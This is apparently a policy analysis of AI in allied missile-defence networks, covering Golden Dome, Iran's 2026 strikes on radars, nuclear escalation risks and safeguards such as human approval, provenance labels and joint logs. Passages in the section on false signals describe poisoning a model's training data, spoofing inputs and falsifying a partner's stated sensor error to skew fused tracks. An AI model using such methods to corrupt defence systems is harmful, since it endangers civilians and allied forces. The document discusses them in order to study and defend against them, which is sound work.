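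By 2028 the Pentagon could plausibly connect more radars and place batteries around Washington, but it is much less likely to have a dependable defence against a surprise attack by a major power. Money and the supply of interceptors are both obstacles. Lawrence (2026), in *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*, reports that the Republican-led Senate Appropriations Committee said Golden Dome's reliance on reconciliation "threatens" its success. Defense Daily reports a Congressional Budget Office estimate that the United States has used between half and two-thirds of its missile interceptors since June 2025. Any Patriot or THAAD interceptors sent to Washington would come from stocks that forces in the Gulf and Asia also need.

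### Software, allied data and interceptor numbers

No government has published interception rates with and without AI, so AI's contribution has to be estimated. State A's 60 interceptors give a rough sense of its size. Each row below holds the chance of stopping each warhead engaged at 96 per cent, and the last column uses Fetter and Wright's figure of about $70 million for each interceptor in Alaska and California.

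| Change | Warheads A can stop | Extra interceptors with the same effect | Their cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: four shots at each warhead | 15 | None | None |
| Better tracks raise each interceptor's chance of hitting from 55% to 66%, so three shots are enough | 20 | 20 | $1.4 billion |
| Two shots, then two more only if both miss | About 25 | 40 | $2.8 billion |

In the last row, A fires two interceptors at each warhead, checks whether they worked, and fires two more only if both missed. That happens about 20 per cent of the time, so A uses an average of 2.4 interceptors per warhead instead of four. Allied radars could leave time for the second pair by tracking missiles earlier. AI might help to judge whether the first pair had worked, but firing in this way remains untested in the American system.

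The largest possible gain from AI, and the least proven, is in telling warheads from decoys. If each of B's missiles released four decoys, a defence able to stop 20 objects would stop only four warheads. Software that identified every decoy would raise that to 20. Without it, A would need five times as many interceptors to do as well. However, Fetter and Wright say that no country has shown it can identify decoys reliably.

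Israel's record does not settle whether better interception makes a first strike more or less tempting. If Israel fired two interceptors at each missile, its overall success rate implies that each interceptor had a 55 to 60 per cent chance of hitting, according to Fetter and Wright. They attribute the result to a small defended area and to Iranian missiles without decoys or other countermeasures. Crews under fire also received software updates. The head of the Missile Defense Agency said his organisation had cut the time needed to send them to less than a week, according to the U.S. Space Force's *Space Force, Air Force leaders discuss Missile Defense Strategy amid growing global*. He did not say how many more missiles the updates helped to stop.

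A better algorithm might choose among the interceptors within range of a missile, but it could not bring others into range. Fetter and Wright calculate that the United States would need about 1,600 interceptors in orbit to have one within reach of a single fast-burning intercontinental missile, because the others would be over different parts of the Earth. For the same reason, even the 7,800 interceptors in the Congressional Budget Office's model could engage only ten missiles at once.

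The number of interceptors also limits how many warheads a defence can stop. Even with perfect software and no misses, State A's 60 interceptors could stop only 60 of B's 100 warheads. Allied data and AI matter most when a defence is already close to stopping the whole attack. That attack could be a few missiles from North Korea, in which case better performance would mostly be reassuring, or what remains of an arsenal after a first strike, in which case it would be alarming. B can estimate A's interceptors from budgets and satellite photographs, but it cannot see a software update or easily tell what an ally's radar has added. A cautious planner in B might therefore assume that A can stop 25 warheads when the true figure is still 15.

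## How might an adversary misread or attack a shared network?

An adversary that cannot tell how much an allied radar adds to its enemy's defences may decide to destroy the radar. Its reason would usually be conventional, such as getting non-nuclear missiles past the interceptors. But some radars and satellites also warn of nuclear attack, so their owner might take an attack on them as the start of a nuclear war. An adversary can also attack the network without damaging equipment, by jamming, faking or corrupting the data that allies share.

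### How a conventional attack can look nuclear

Analysts had long worried that American conventional strikes might unintentionally threaten another state's nuclear forces. Acton (2018), in *Inadvertent Escalation and the Entanglement of Nuclear Command-and Control Capabilities*, also examined the reverse case, in which a Russian or Chinese strike alarms Washington. Acton, a nuclear policy scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, gives the example of a war in Europe:

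1. American early-warning satellites detect both nuclear and conventional launches. They would warn of a nuclear attack on the United States, and they also help defenders in Europe prepare for conventional missiles.
2. Russia fires conventional missiles at targets in Europe, and the defences stop many of them.
3. Russia attacks the American warning system so that more of its missiles get through. Acton calls this an "incidental attack", because the damage to nuclear warning is a side effect.
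4. Washington loses part of its nuclear warning and has to guess why. It may conclude that Russia wants to make sure nobody can intercept a limited nuclear strike on the United States.

Acton calls the mistake in the last step "misinterpreted warning". As he put it in Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear*, "from our perspective, it looks like Russia is preparing for nuclear war".

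Escalation can also happen without a mistake about the enemy's intentions. American strategy aims to limit damage to the country in a nuclear war, partly by finding the enemy's mobile missiles and intercepting those it launches, and both tasks depend on sensors. If China were destroying those sensors in a conventional war, American leaders might correctly believe that China had no nuclear plans, yet fear that they could not protect the country if the war later turned nuclear. Acton calls this the closing of the "damage-limitation window", and it gives leaders a reason to act while the sensors still work.

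American strikes on Russian or Chinese radars would create a different fear, that the United States was preparing to destroy their nuclear forces. Acton (2019) notes in *For Better or For Worse* that China seems to be considering plans to launch its missiles while an attack is still on its way. A state with such plans has more to fear from losing its warning radars, because without them it might lose its missiles before it knew an attack was coming.

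Acton thinks the result is more likely to be nuclear threats, or conventional strikes deep inside the attacker's territory, than nuclear use. Such strikes could still widen a war that both sides had been trying to limit.

Entanglement might, however, protect the sensors by deterring attacks on them. In 2018 the United States said it would consider using nuclear weapons in response to non-nuclear attacks on the warning and command systems of its own or its allies' nuclear forces. If Moscow believed this, it might leave the satellites alone. Acton considers the threat disproportionate and thinks an adversary might dismiss it as bluster. No war between major nuclear powers has tested either view. The risk depends largely on whether leaders under attack would think of the conventional explanation, so Acton expects the risk to fall if officials know about that explanation beforehand.

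AI could increase the number of sensors worth attacking. A radar built to watch for intercontinental missiles is of little use in a regional battle if its data are too coarse or arrive too late. Software that combines those data with readings from other sensors might make the radar useful to a battery commander, and therefore a target. The same software could make the loss of one radar less serious by extracting more information from the remaining sensors. Which effect is larger would depend on how many spare sensors the allies had.

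### When the sensor is on an ally's soil

The Royal Air Force operates one of the large early-warning radars in the American network, at Fylingdales in northern England. In 2019 Acton judged it the only one likely to contribute much to defence against conventional missiles. He expected others to take on that role if Russia, China or the United States built longer-range conventional missiles.

If Russia damaged the Fylingdales radar during a war in the Baltic states, British leaders might see an attack on their country, meant to help conventional missiles reach air bases in Europe. American leaders might worry more about the gap in their own nuclear warning. Both would be right about the effect, but they could favour very different responses. Because Britain has its own nuclear weapons, the damage could alarm two nuclear powers.

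An attacker could easily misjudge how seriously Washington would take the loss of an allied radar. A planner in Moscow might see a radar in Yorkshire as a regional target, and a much less provocative one than a radar in Alaska. But if the Yorkshire radar covers a part of the sky that no other radar covers, Washington could regard its loss as equally serious.

If a shared AI system wrongly labelled a strike on warning radars "preparation for nuclear attack", both allied governments would probably make the same mistake. That label is plausible because the model would have learned from simulations. If most simulated nuclear attacks began with the loss of warning radars, the model would treat such a loss as strong evidence of a nuclear attack. No government has said that it uses a model in this way.

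### Iran's strikes on radars in 2026

Iran's retaliation after the American and Israeli attack of 28 February 2026 shows that incidental attacks are realistic. *US and allied radar sites in the Middle East struck* (Beaule, Charalambous and Inal, 2026) uses satellite images and verified videos to identify at least ten radar sites that Iranian drones or missiles apparently struck. The table lists the best-documented cases and one that early reports probably got wrong.

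| Place | Reported damage | Owner | How certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muwaffaq Salti Air Base, Jordan | THAAD radar destroyed | United States | High; a US official confirmed it |
| Umm Dahal, Qatar | Damage to at least one face of a long-range AN/FPS-132 radar | Qatar | High for the damage, but it is unclear whether the radar still worked |
| Ruwais and Sader, United Arab Emirates | Damage to sheds used for THAAD radars | Unclear | High for the buildings, lower for the radars |
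| Near Prince Sultan Air Base, Saudi Arabia | Burnt tent that had sheltered a THAAD radar | Unclear | High for the tent, but the radar may have been elsewhere |
| US Fifth Fleet headquarters, Bahrain | Damaged dome, which early claims identified as a radar | United States | Later images suggest satellite communications equipment |

The Jordanian case is the clearest. *Radar bases housing key US missile interceptor hit in Jordan, Saudi Arabia*, a CNN analysis by Bordeaux and Mezzofiore, found that all five trailers carrying the radar appeared destroyed or seriously damaged. Two craters nearby suggested that Iran needed more than one attempt. A US official later confirmed the loss, according to NDTV.

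Accounts of the Emirati sites differ. CNN could not tell whether the radars were inside the sheds or whether they belonged to the United States or the Emirates. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iran has hit far more U.S. military assets than reported* (2026), a reprint of a Washington Post investigation, lists THAAD radars and equipment at both sites as damaged or destroyed. The Post counted 228 damaged structures and pieces of equipment at 15 US military sites. It left out radars that allies own and operate, so its total understates the damage to the shared network.

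Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had "completely destroyed" the radar in Qatar, according to The Express Tribune's *Iran claims it destroyed US missile tracking radar in Qatar* (2026). But satellite images showed damage to the north-eastern face, one of three, and water left by firefighters. In April The Aviationist (2026) reported that photographs from the ground suggested worse damage than the satellite images had. Neither the satellite images nor the photographs can show whether the other two faces still worked.

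### Did the radars warn of nuclear attack?

The radar in Qatar is the only one on the list with an obvious link to nuclear warning. It is the type at the core of the American early-warning network, according to Mostly Missile Defense's *U.S. to Sell Large Early Warning Radar to Qatar* (2013). TWZ's *Iranian Attacks On Prized Missile Defense Radars Are A Wake-Up Call* reports that related radars in the United States, Greenland and Britain provide strategic warning.

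But official documents describe the radar as part of Qatar's own defences. The notice of sale in the Federal Register (2013), the US government's official journal, said it would protect Qatar and reduce the country's dependence on American forces. Federal Register's *36(b)(5)(C) Arms Sales Notification* (2016) replaced the original model with one that could detect ballistic missiles up to 5,000 km away, and raised the estimated price to $2 billion. Both notices list missile warning among the radar's uses, but neither lists warning of a nuclear attack on the United States.

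Geometry also suggests that any such role was small. Because the Earth curves, a radar can see a distant object only if the object is high enough to appear above the horizon. Ignoring the slight bending of radio waves in the atmosphere, the minimum height is:

h = R × (1 / cos(d/R) − 1)

Here R is the Earth's radius, about 6,371 km, and d is the distance along the ground, with d/R in radians. Some Russian intercontinental missiles are based about 3,000 km north of Qatar, where a missile would have to be nearly 800 km up before the radar could see it. A missile bound for the United States would fly north, away from Qatar, so the required height would rise faster than the missile did, and the missile would probably stay out of sight for the whole flight. The radar was well placed to watch Iran, but not to warn Americans of a Russian attack.

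The THAAD radars had even less to do with nuclear warning, because their main task was to guide interceptors against regional missiles. Iran seems to have attacked them for that reason. The analyst Sam Lair told Beaule and colleagues that damaging the radars would make it much harder for the United States and its Gulf partners to detect and defend against missiles.

It is unclear how well Iran's attacks on radar sites worked. About 5 per cent of the missiles and drones aimed at the Emirates got through until 9 March, and 25 per cent did on 10 March, after which the government stopped publishing complete figures. But Iran had damaged the Emirati radar sites more than a week earlier, so the loss of radars cannot easily explain the sudden increase. William Alberque, a former NATO arms control official, said that losing one THAAD radar left defenders only "partially blinded", because they could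 combine data from other radars.

### How Washington reacted

The American military treated the losses as a regional equipment problem. The Pentagon declined to discuss the damage, and US Central Command disputed experts' assessment that it was extensive. At the government's request, two large satellite companies limited or delayed the release of images from the region. The United States continued its bombing campaign and rushed to replace the radar in Jordan. None of these accounts mentions a nuclear alert or threat in response.

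Iran's strike on a radar in Jordan raised doubts about the defence of South Korea, about 8,000 km away. The radar was hard to replace because manufacturers had built only 16 of its type for all customers, according to TWZ. The shortage soon affected South Korea. In March the Washington Post reported that the Pentagon was moving parts of a THAAD system from there to the Middle East. President Lee Jae Myung said that South Korea had opposed moving American air defences but "cannot fully impose our position", according to Stars and Stripes (2026). In April the commander of US forces in Korea told senators that the THAAD system had not left the peninsula, Stars and Stripes reported. He said his forces had moved equipment around to prepare to transfer interceptors, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Moves Missile Defenses to Middle East*.

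### A weak test of the nuclear danger

The lack of nuclear escalation is little evidence for or against Acton's argument, because even if he is right, we would not expect escalation in a war like this one. His argument concerns wars between nuclear powers. Iran had no nuclear weapons, so American leaders had no reason to think that it was clearing the way for a nuclear strike, and they did not need the radars to limit the damage from one.

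*What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* (2026) examines Iran from 2023 to mid-2025, when it might have been able to build a nuclear weapon quickly, and concludes that its nuclear programme invited attack instead of deterring it. Fear of a future Iranian bomb therefore helped bring about war, but that is different from fear of a nuclear strike within the hour.

The Iranian case supports the first part of Acton's argument. Within days of coming under attack, Iran targeted warning and missile defence radars for conventional reasons. It used drones that cost a tiny fraction of the price of a radar, so many states could do the same. Russia's reported involvement makes the case a little more relevant to nuclear powers. The Post had reported earlier that Moscow gave Iran intelligence for targeting American forces, though it is not known whether that intelligence helped Iran find the radars.

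In May 2024, Ukraine attacked Russia's Armavir radar station, which is part of Russia's nuclear warning system. Satellite images showed significant damage to one of the station's radars. Russia's published doctrine allowed a nuclear response to attacks that would disrupt its ability to retaliate, and American officials raised concerns about the strike with Ukraine. Russia did not use nuclear weapons, which suggests that a nuclear power can lose part of its warning network without assuming that a nuclear attack is coming. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, and Russia had other sensors. Russia might have responded differently if American missiles had hit the station during a war between Russia and NATO.

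### China's objection to the radar in South Korea

An adversary may count an allied radar as part of American homeland defence even if both allies deny it. The United States and South Korea announced in July 2016 that they would deploy a THAAD battery at Seongju, and it arrived in 2017. China and Russia protested that the battery's radar could collect data from beyond the Korean Peninsula, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Redeploys THAAD Defense System from South Korea to Middle East* (2026).

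China was mainly concerned about the radar. If the radar tracked a Chinese intercontinental missile early in flight and passed the track to the United States, the interceptors in Alaska would have a better chance of hitting the warhead. Chinese specialists also worried that the radar could detect the missile releasing its decoys, which would help the defenders tell the decoys from the warhead. At the time, China had far fewer long-range missiles than Russia, so it had more reason to fear a small improvement in American defences.

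Washington and Seoul replied that the battery was directed solely at North Korea. They could also point out that THAAD interceptors are designed for short- and medium-range missiles and have a range of about 200 km, so they could not stop a Chinese missile on its way to America. That is a good answer about the interceptors, but it does not settle the question of the radar. South Korea's defence ministry said the radar would operate in the mode that guides interceptors, which has a shorter range than the mode for watching missiles as they rise.

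China had no reliable way to check this. The two modes use the same equipment, so a satellite photograph cannot show which one the crew has selected or where the data go. In October 2017 South Korea offered a political assurance instead. Its foreign minister said the government was not considering more THAAD batteries, would not join the American missile defence network and did not expect its cooperation with the United States and Japan to become a military alliance. Relations with China improved afterwards, but a later South Korean government said these statements did not bind it.

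The events of 2026 probably strengthened China's case. South Korea's president said publicly that he could not stop Washington from moving American air defences. According to Financial News (2026), a senior Pentagon official told Congress that one strength of the American system was that such equipment could be moved to where it was needed most. If Washington decides where the battery goes, Chinese planners have good reason to assume that it also decides who receives the radar's data.

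Adding AI would make assurances about what a radar can do harder to believe. A new model might extract a useful track from readings that older software discarded as too faint, without any visible change to the radar. Even an honest assurance might be out of date after the next software update.

### Golden Dome and allied sensors

Russia and China called Golden Dome deeply destabilising in a joint statement in May 2025. They accused the United States of rejecting the link between offensive and defensive weapons, in which one side's defences affect how many missiles the other thinks it needs. Later that month, China's foreign ministry urged Washington to abandon the project. The Kremlin's spokesman was milder, calling the project a sovereign matter for the United States and suggesting that it might lead to new talks on strategic stability.

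For years American officials could say that their homeland defences were meant for North Korea or Iran and were too small to threaten Russia or China. Golden Dome makes that answer less convincing. In AFCEA's *Advancing the Golden Dome Shield*, General Guillot of Northern Command describes the project as a response to threats from several countries. He told Congress that China had more than 600 nuclear warheads and was developing weapons designed to complicate missile defence, and that Russia had the greatest capacity to threaten North America. The United States now replies that it is entitled to defend itself against growing arsenals. That may be reasonable, but it confirms that the system is meant to counter Russian and Chinese missiles.

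Washington has also given adversaries grounds for counting allied sensors as part of the shield. A 2015 graphic from the US Missile Defense Agency, reproduced by TWZ, presents THAAD-type radars and the large early-warning radars as parts of one global network, and General Guetlein plans to integrate allied capabilities eventually. An industry executive quoted by AFCEA called sharing data with allies a "tricky piece" of the project, so the allied contribution may be small for years, but Chinese planners would still have to prepare for a large one.

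This could matter most in a war over Taiwan. China might want to destroy the American radars in Japan so that its conventional missiles could reach bases there and on Guam. If Golden Dome also depended on those radars, the same attack would weaken the defence of American cities, and Washington could fear that it would soon be unable to limit the damage from a strike on them. Japan would also have been attacked, perhaps before it had decided whether to join the war. Better integration would improve the defence of both countries but make it harder to keep a war over Taiwan limited.

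### False signals, corrupted data and jamming

Attacks on data can achieve some of the same results without a visible strike. In *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, a study carried out with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist, Kunertova (2026) argues that AI does not create entirely new kinds of weakness but makes existing ones more consequential, because more decisions come to depend on the same data and models.

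Jamming drowns out a sensor or radio link with noise. Operators usually notice that something is wrong, but they may not know what they are missing. Spoofing is harder to spot because it uses false signals that look real, such as signals showing an aircraft that is not there. An adversary can also corrupt a model's training data long before the model is used. If someone relabels one type of missile as harmless in the training set, the finished model may ignore that missile years later but otherwise work normally.

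An adversary could also flood a system with meaningless or misleading inputs. A learned classifier may keep giving high-confidence answers when a person might recognise that the picture is confused and wait for it to clear. An adversary can deceive the people using the system as well. Shanahan warns that adversaries could fake audio or video of leaders making statements in a crisis, or write false messages for particular military audiences.

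The experts in Kunertova's study thought the most likely attacks on NATO's military AI were blinding surveillance sensors, spreading misinformation to confuse the models, damaging undersea cables, and spying on suppliers' laboratories. They rated people as more vulnerable than data, algorithms or computers. These judgements come from interviews and a closed workshop, not from attacks on a real system.

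Interference can also lead to the problem Acton describes. Kunertova warns that it may be hard to tell foreign interference from an ordinary failure in a complex AI system. If a warning network lost its tracks during a crisis, officers might mistake a faulty update for an enemy attack, or the reverse. The first mistake would be especially dangerous if the network also warned of nuclear attack, because a state could wrongly fear that its enemy was blinding it.

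### One partner's weak security

A shared network gives an intruder more places to get in. If each partner independently has a 5 per cent chance of a serious intrusion in a year, the chance that at least one of ten partners suffers one is 40 per cent (1 − 0.95^10). This calculation assumes that all ten are equally careful, but in practice an intruder would look for the weakest.

How far the damage spreads depends on how the software treats each partner's data. A common way to combine two estimates of a missile's position gives more weight to the more precise one. If the typical errors of radars A and B are a and b, the weight on B's estimate is:

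(1/b²) / (1/a² + 1/b²)

Suppose A's radar has a typical error of 100 metres and B's 300 metres. The software gives B's estimate a weight of 10 per cent, so a false reading from B that is 5 km out moves the combined track by 500 metres. If an intruder also changes B's stated error to 30 metres, the weight rises to 92 per cent and the track moves by 4.6 km, which would send A's interceptor to the wrong place even though A's radar is working properly.

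Engineers can make the software reject readings that differ too much from the others. This works well when several sensors contradict a false one. With only two, the software can detect a conflict but cannot identify which sensor is wrong, and a state that depends on its partner's radar has nothing to compare it with. Secrecy makes this worse because allies often share finished tracks but withhold the raw data that would reveal a fault.

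Bad data can also travel from conventional systems to nuclear ones. Shanahan warns that errors from manipulated inputs could spread across linked systems, with small mistakes growing as one model's output becomes another's input. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate systems for nuclear command, control and communications, and many more conventional networks feed into them or could. A false track that entered through an ally's air defence radar might influence an American nuclear assessment, and the assessors might not know where the track came from.

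The strongest case for accepting these risks is that a network survives physical attack better than separate batteries do. Isler (2026), in *The New Era of Air and Missile Defense*, argues that fixed sensors proved vulnerable in the war with Iran, and that batteries should be able to fire on data from any sensor so that they can keep firing after losing a radar. In such a design, he writes, "the network becomes the fire-control system". Isler is a retired US Air Force general who works for Northrop Grumman, the main contractor for IBCS, and he acknowledges the conflict of interest. His argument fits what happened to the radars in 2026. But false data from any source on the network could also mislead a battery, so the design removes some physical risk while adding digital risk.

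### Probing the gaps between national rules

Allies differ on who may authorise a shot, what data they will release and what partners may do with it. Isler notes that some allies may forbid partners from using their sensor data to guide attacks on launchers. An adversary can look for these differences by sending a drone or aircraft towards a border and watching which radars switch on, who responds and how quickly.

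Suppose State A fires automatically at unidentified drones, and its neighbour State B requires an officer's approval. An adversary that discovered this could send its drones through B's airspace to gain time. It could also fly decoys towards A to use up A's interceptors. To divide the allies, it might send an ambiguous aircraft along the border, so that A shot it down while B was still trying to identify it. The two governments would then have to explain why they had treated the same aircraft differently.

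Automation makes some response rules easier to discover. Officers vary in their judgement, but software with a fixed threshold responds the same way to the same approach, so an adversary may be able to find the threshold with a few harmless flights. Giving all the allies the same threshold would remove the differences between them, but an adversary that learned the rule in one country would then know it for every country.

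An adversary may also misread a state's role in the network, because national restrictions on how data is used are usually secret. It might attack a state whose data was only used to warn civilians. A US official told the Post that Iran may have hit bases in Bahrain and Kuwait hardest because those countries had allowed attacks from their territory. If so, Iran distinguished between hosts by what it could observe, such as rocket launchers firing from the desert, but it had no comparable way to see what each host allowed its partners to do with radar data.

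Repeated probing can also change what the defenders regard as normal. Before the war of October 1973, Egypt held so many exercises near the Suez Canal that Israeli intelligence took the final build-up for another one. A model that learns from recent activity could likewise classify an attack as routine if an adversary had flown the same pattern harmlessly for months. In a shared system, the adversary could fly the pattern near one ally and then attack another, because flights near one ally could affect the model used by all of them.

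## Which safeguards address these risks?

The usual safeguard against a bad recommendation is a rule that a person must approve it. This rule helps less than it seems to in missile defence, because the officer may have only seconds to decide and one picture of the situation. Other safeguards give the officer something to check the recommendation against, or settle part of the decision before a launch. Most of them take time, cost money or reduce secrecy. Governments have published almost nothing on how well these safeguards work with AI that allies share, so the case for them rests mainly on past accidents and simple arithmetic.

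### What a human decision adds

An officer's authority to reject a network's targets is useful only if the officer has information beyond the network's labels. Suppose a network labels 100 tracks "hostile", and ten of them are friendly aircraft. An officer who sees only the labels cannot tell which ten. If the officer rejects five tracks at random, the battery will on average still fire at nine or ten friendly aircraft, and four or five real threats will get through. Now suppose the officer also sees whether each aircraft answers a coded radio signal. If this check identifies eight of the ten friendly aircraft and wrongly clears one threat, the battery will fire at two friendly aircraft and 89 threats.

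In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that such software shapes a decision before any person is involved, because it selects the targets and options that appear on the screen. They want the Pentagon to name one accountable person for each engagement and to have operators review every AI-generated target at each stage. Those reviews are realistic for an airstrike that officers plan over an hour, but not for a crew facing several missiles at once.

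The Pentagon says that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. But an unpublished US targeting doctrine from April 2026 describes future systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. Because the passage is about future systems and the doctrine covers targeting in general, it does not show that any interceptor battery works this way now.

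### Sensors that do not share software

A second sensor with its own software guards against a false alarm caused by a single fault, but requiring both sensors to detect an attack means missing more attacks. In the earlier illustrative figures, the satellite system detects 990 of 1,000 attacks, but only 980 are detected by both it and the radar system, so requiring both doubles the missed attacks from 10 to 20. The right rule therefore depends on what the alarm sets off. Detection by one sensor should be enough to send people to shelters or wake a battery crew, but a nuclear response should require detection by both.

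Allies that want independent sensors must pay for two sets of software, train them on different data and maintain separate links. The best evidence that this is worth the money comes from June 1980, when Strategic Air Command could compare NORAD's false warning with data it received directly from the sensors.

Pressure to field equipment quickly works against independent testing. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that in September 2026 the US defence secretary told the services to reuse one another's test results and safety reviews for counter-drone systems. This should get equipment to crews sooner, but if the first test missed a flaw, every service that relied on that test would miss it too.

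### Labels showing where a track came from

Allies can easily count the same observation twice. Suppose States A and B each send State C a track with a typical error of 100 metres. If the errors are independent, C's software can average the two tracks and cut the typical error to about 71 metres (100/√2). If B merely relayed A's track, the average is no more accurate than the original, but C's screen will still show an error of 71 metres.

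A label listing the sensors and models behind each track would let C's software recognise the copy. The label could also give each model's version and its tested error rate for that type of target. Link 16 already attaches a quality number to each track, but that number describes the accuracy of the position, not how anyone identified the object.

The main drawback is that a label might reveal that a secret satellite had seen the missile. Allies could use code numbers instead. If two tracks were both labeled "Source 14", a partner would know that they had a common origin but not what the source was. A partner that collected enough of these labels could probably still work it out.

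Shanahan proposes a similar rule for nuclear planning that would require analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. This would take little effort, but an analyst may not know that a paragraph from another office began as a language model's summary. The West Point experiment offers some indirect support for including a model's test record on the label.

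### A veto and a way to work alone

A national veto lets a state's own officer stop a partner's software from committing the state's weapons. Its effect depends on what happens if the officer does not answer in time. If the battery then fires, the officer is only "on the loop", able to stop a launch but not required to approve it, whatever the agreement calls it. A government might choose different defaults for different threats, such as holding fire when the target could be an aircraft and firing at ballistic missiles heading for its cities.

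The veto is of little use to a state that cannot defend itself after a partner cuts the link. A federated network makes separate operation easier, but crews still have to practise it. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado had only a partial link to its headquarters. The crew of a disconnected battery has less information, so it should usually have narrower permission to fire at any target that might have people aboard.

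Allies could test this by running the same simulated attack twice, with and without the link. If a battery stopped 18 of 20 missiles when connected and 11 when alone, its government would know how much protection it would lose by operating alone. Maintaining that option requires training time, spare equipment and a second version of the software. Ukraine's return to older radio links during the Starshield dispute suggests that even a poor fallback is useful.

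The United States has sought a related protection for itself. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs officials to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable or materially change AI that American forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Canada and Poland get no equivalent protection against a U.S. government decision. They could seek one in their own agreements, though a contract would not restore a missing track during an attack.

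### Who may raise the level of automation

Golden Dome's planned automation setting shows why allies need to agree on limits beforehand. An agreement could specify which officers may raise the level of automation, which targets and area the higher level covers, and how soon those officers must tell partners about the change. It could also make the increase expire after, for example, six hours unless an officer renews it, so that a setting chosen in a panic does not last for weeks.

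Limits on automatic fire are safer when they are based on measurements rather than a model's labels. No airliner flies above 50 km, so allowing automatic fire only at fast objects above that height would avoid most of the worst mistakes. Allowing it against anything labeled a "ballistic missile" would be riskier, because the software might mislabel an aircraft, as Patriot units reportedly did with an American F/A-18 in 2003. But a height limit would not help Patriot batteries much, since they intercept missiles at heights where aircraft also fly.

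Allied crews can work with graded permission to fire, as they do under the "weapons hold", "tight" and "free" settings. No comparable public record exists for a learned model that assigns targets across several countries. Gopalaswamy and Dant describe a different failure, in which nobody had the authority to act. Drones flew over Joint Base Langley-Eustis in Virginia on 17 consecutive nights in December 2023, and the base detected them but could not establish their purpose.

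### When delay costs lives

A good objection to slowing decisions down is that if a missile is real, people may die because the interceptor was fired too late, and firing it in time does not attack anyone's territory. Under the September memo on counter-drone systems, commanders are to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment. The memo covers getting systems into service and does not change the rules for firing them, but the same reasoning applies to the decision to fire.

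Suppose an extra check exposes 80 per cent of friendly aircraft that the software has labelled hostile, but makes one in ten real interceptions too late. The result depends on how many of the labels are right:

| Situation | Real threats among 100 "hostile" tracks | Mistaken shots the check prevents | Threats it lets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy bombardment | 95 | 4 | 9.5 |
| Quiet period | 5 | 76 | 0.5 |

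Under bombardment, the check is worthwhile only if a mistaken shot is more than about 2.4 times as bad as a missed threat, but in the quiet period it is worthwhile even if a missed threat is 150 times as bad as a mistaken shot. These rates are invented, but they illustrate why a single approval rule for peace and war would work poorly.

The objection is therefore strongest for ballistic missiles during an attack, when few tracks could be aircraft. It is weaker for low, slow objects, and it does not apply to strikes on launchers, which hit another country's territory. Interceptors can also alarm countries outside the conflict. One launched from Alaska against a North Korean missile would fly towards Russia, whose radar operators might mistake it for an attack.

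### Logs and joint reviews

Without a common record, allies may repeat a mistake because each saw only part of it. An article in The Space Review proposes that systems record their observations and the confidence in each, the options they considered and how they scored them, and the model version in use. An investigator could then tell a poor decision from a reasonable decision based on bad data. The article warns against using a second model to explain the decision afterwards, because the explanation may be plausible but false.

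Allied logs should also record what each officer's screen showed, since partners often receive different versions of the air picture. Storage is cheap, but governments may not want to reveal secret sensors or admit fault. The British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found several fixable problems, but neither Kuwait nor the United States appears to have published a final investigation of the F-15Es lost in March 2026. Allies could avoid some of this delay by choosing a joint investigation team with the necessary security clearances in advance. The team could also review near misses.

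### Exercises with false data

Exercises with false tracks test whether crews notice a bad label and how far the error spreads. Airport security services similarly insert pictures of fictional weapons into X-ray images of real bags. In an exercise, allies could introduce a false track at one partner's radar and check whether it reaches another partner's nuclear warning centre.

A short test may make a crew look more reliable than it is. A crew that accepts 8 per cent of wrong labels has a 43 per cent chance of correctly rejecting ten in a row (0.92^10). Examiners would need to present about 36 wrong labels to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the crew accept at least one.

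These exercises take time from other training, and the false data can enter live warning systems, as it did at NORAD in November 1979. Engineers should run the exercises on separate computers and mark every test message so that live systems reject it. Shanahan also warns that no simulation can capture the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis, so good results cannot rule out a serious failure.

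### The US directive on autonomous weapons

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which also covers semi-autonomous functions. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a phrase that officials have never clearly defined. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official in charge of the policy, told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon.

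US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to approve some fully autonomous weapons before development and again before use. It exempts operator-supervised systems that provide local defence of a base or ship against sudden or overwhelming attacks. Defending the whole United States would probably not count as local, so a fully automated Golden Dome would be less likely to qualify than a Patriot battery guarding its own base.

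Rosen and Anderson-Samways say that the directive leaves out decision support. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* is less categorical, noting that the definition covers systems that can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". That wording could describe command software as well as a drone, it says, but people usually apply it to the drone. On either reading, a tool such as CBC2 that only shows officers the situation and some options probably falls outside the directive. Golden Dome's software might need senior approval at one automation setting but not at another.

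President Trump's June 2026 memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by about 3 September, and to review it every year. In July, Tan (2026) argued for a limited update in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, because people still disagree about what an autonomous weapon is. The Pentagon did not appear to have published a new version by early December. Any update would bind American forces but not a Canadian or Polish crew using the same network.

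The Pentagon's broader guidance on responsible AI does cover decision support, but it is only a memo. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) says that the audit office GAO surveyed officials in charge of ten military AI projects. Four said their projects' requirements did not align with the guidance, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. The office that teaches the guidance had filled three of its ten posts. The survey covered a small sample, ten of more than 300 projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage.

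Congress may write stricter rules into law. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes a Senate committee bill that would require a way for people to stop a system, manual control as a fallback, records of how the system selected targets, and a central log of failures and near misses. These requirements match several of the safeguards above but would cover only American systems. The Pentagon office that would check them also faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

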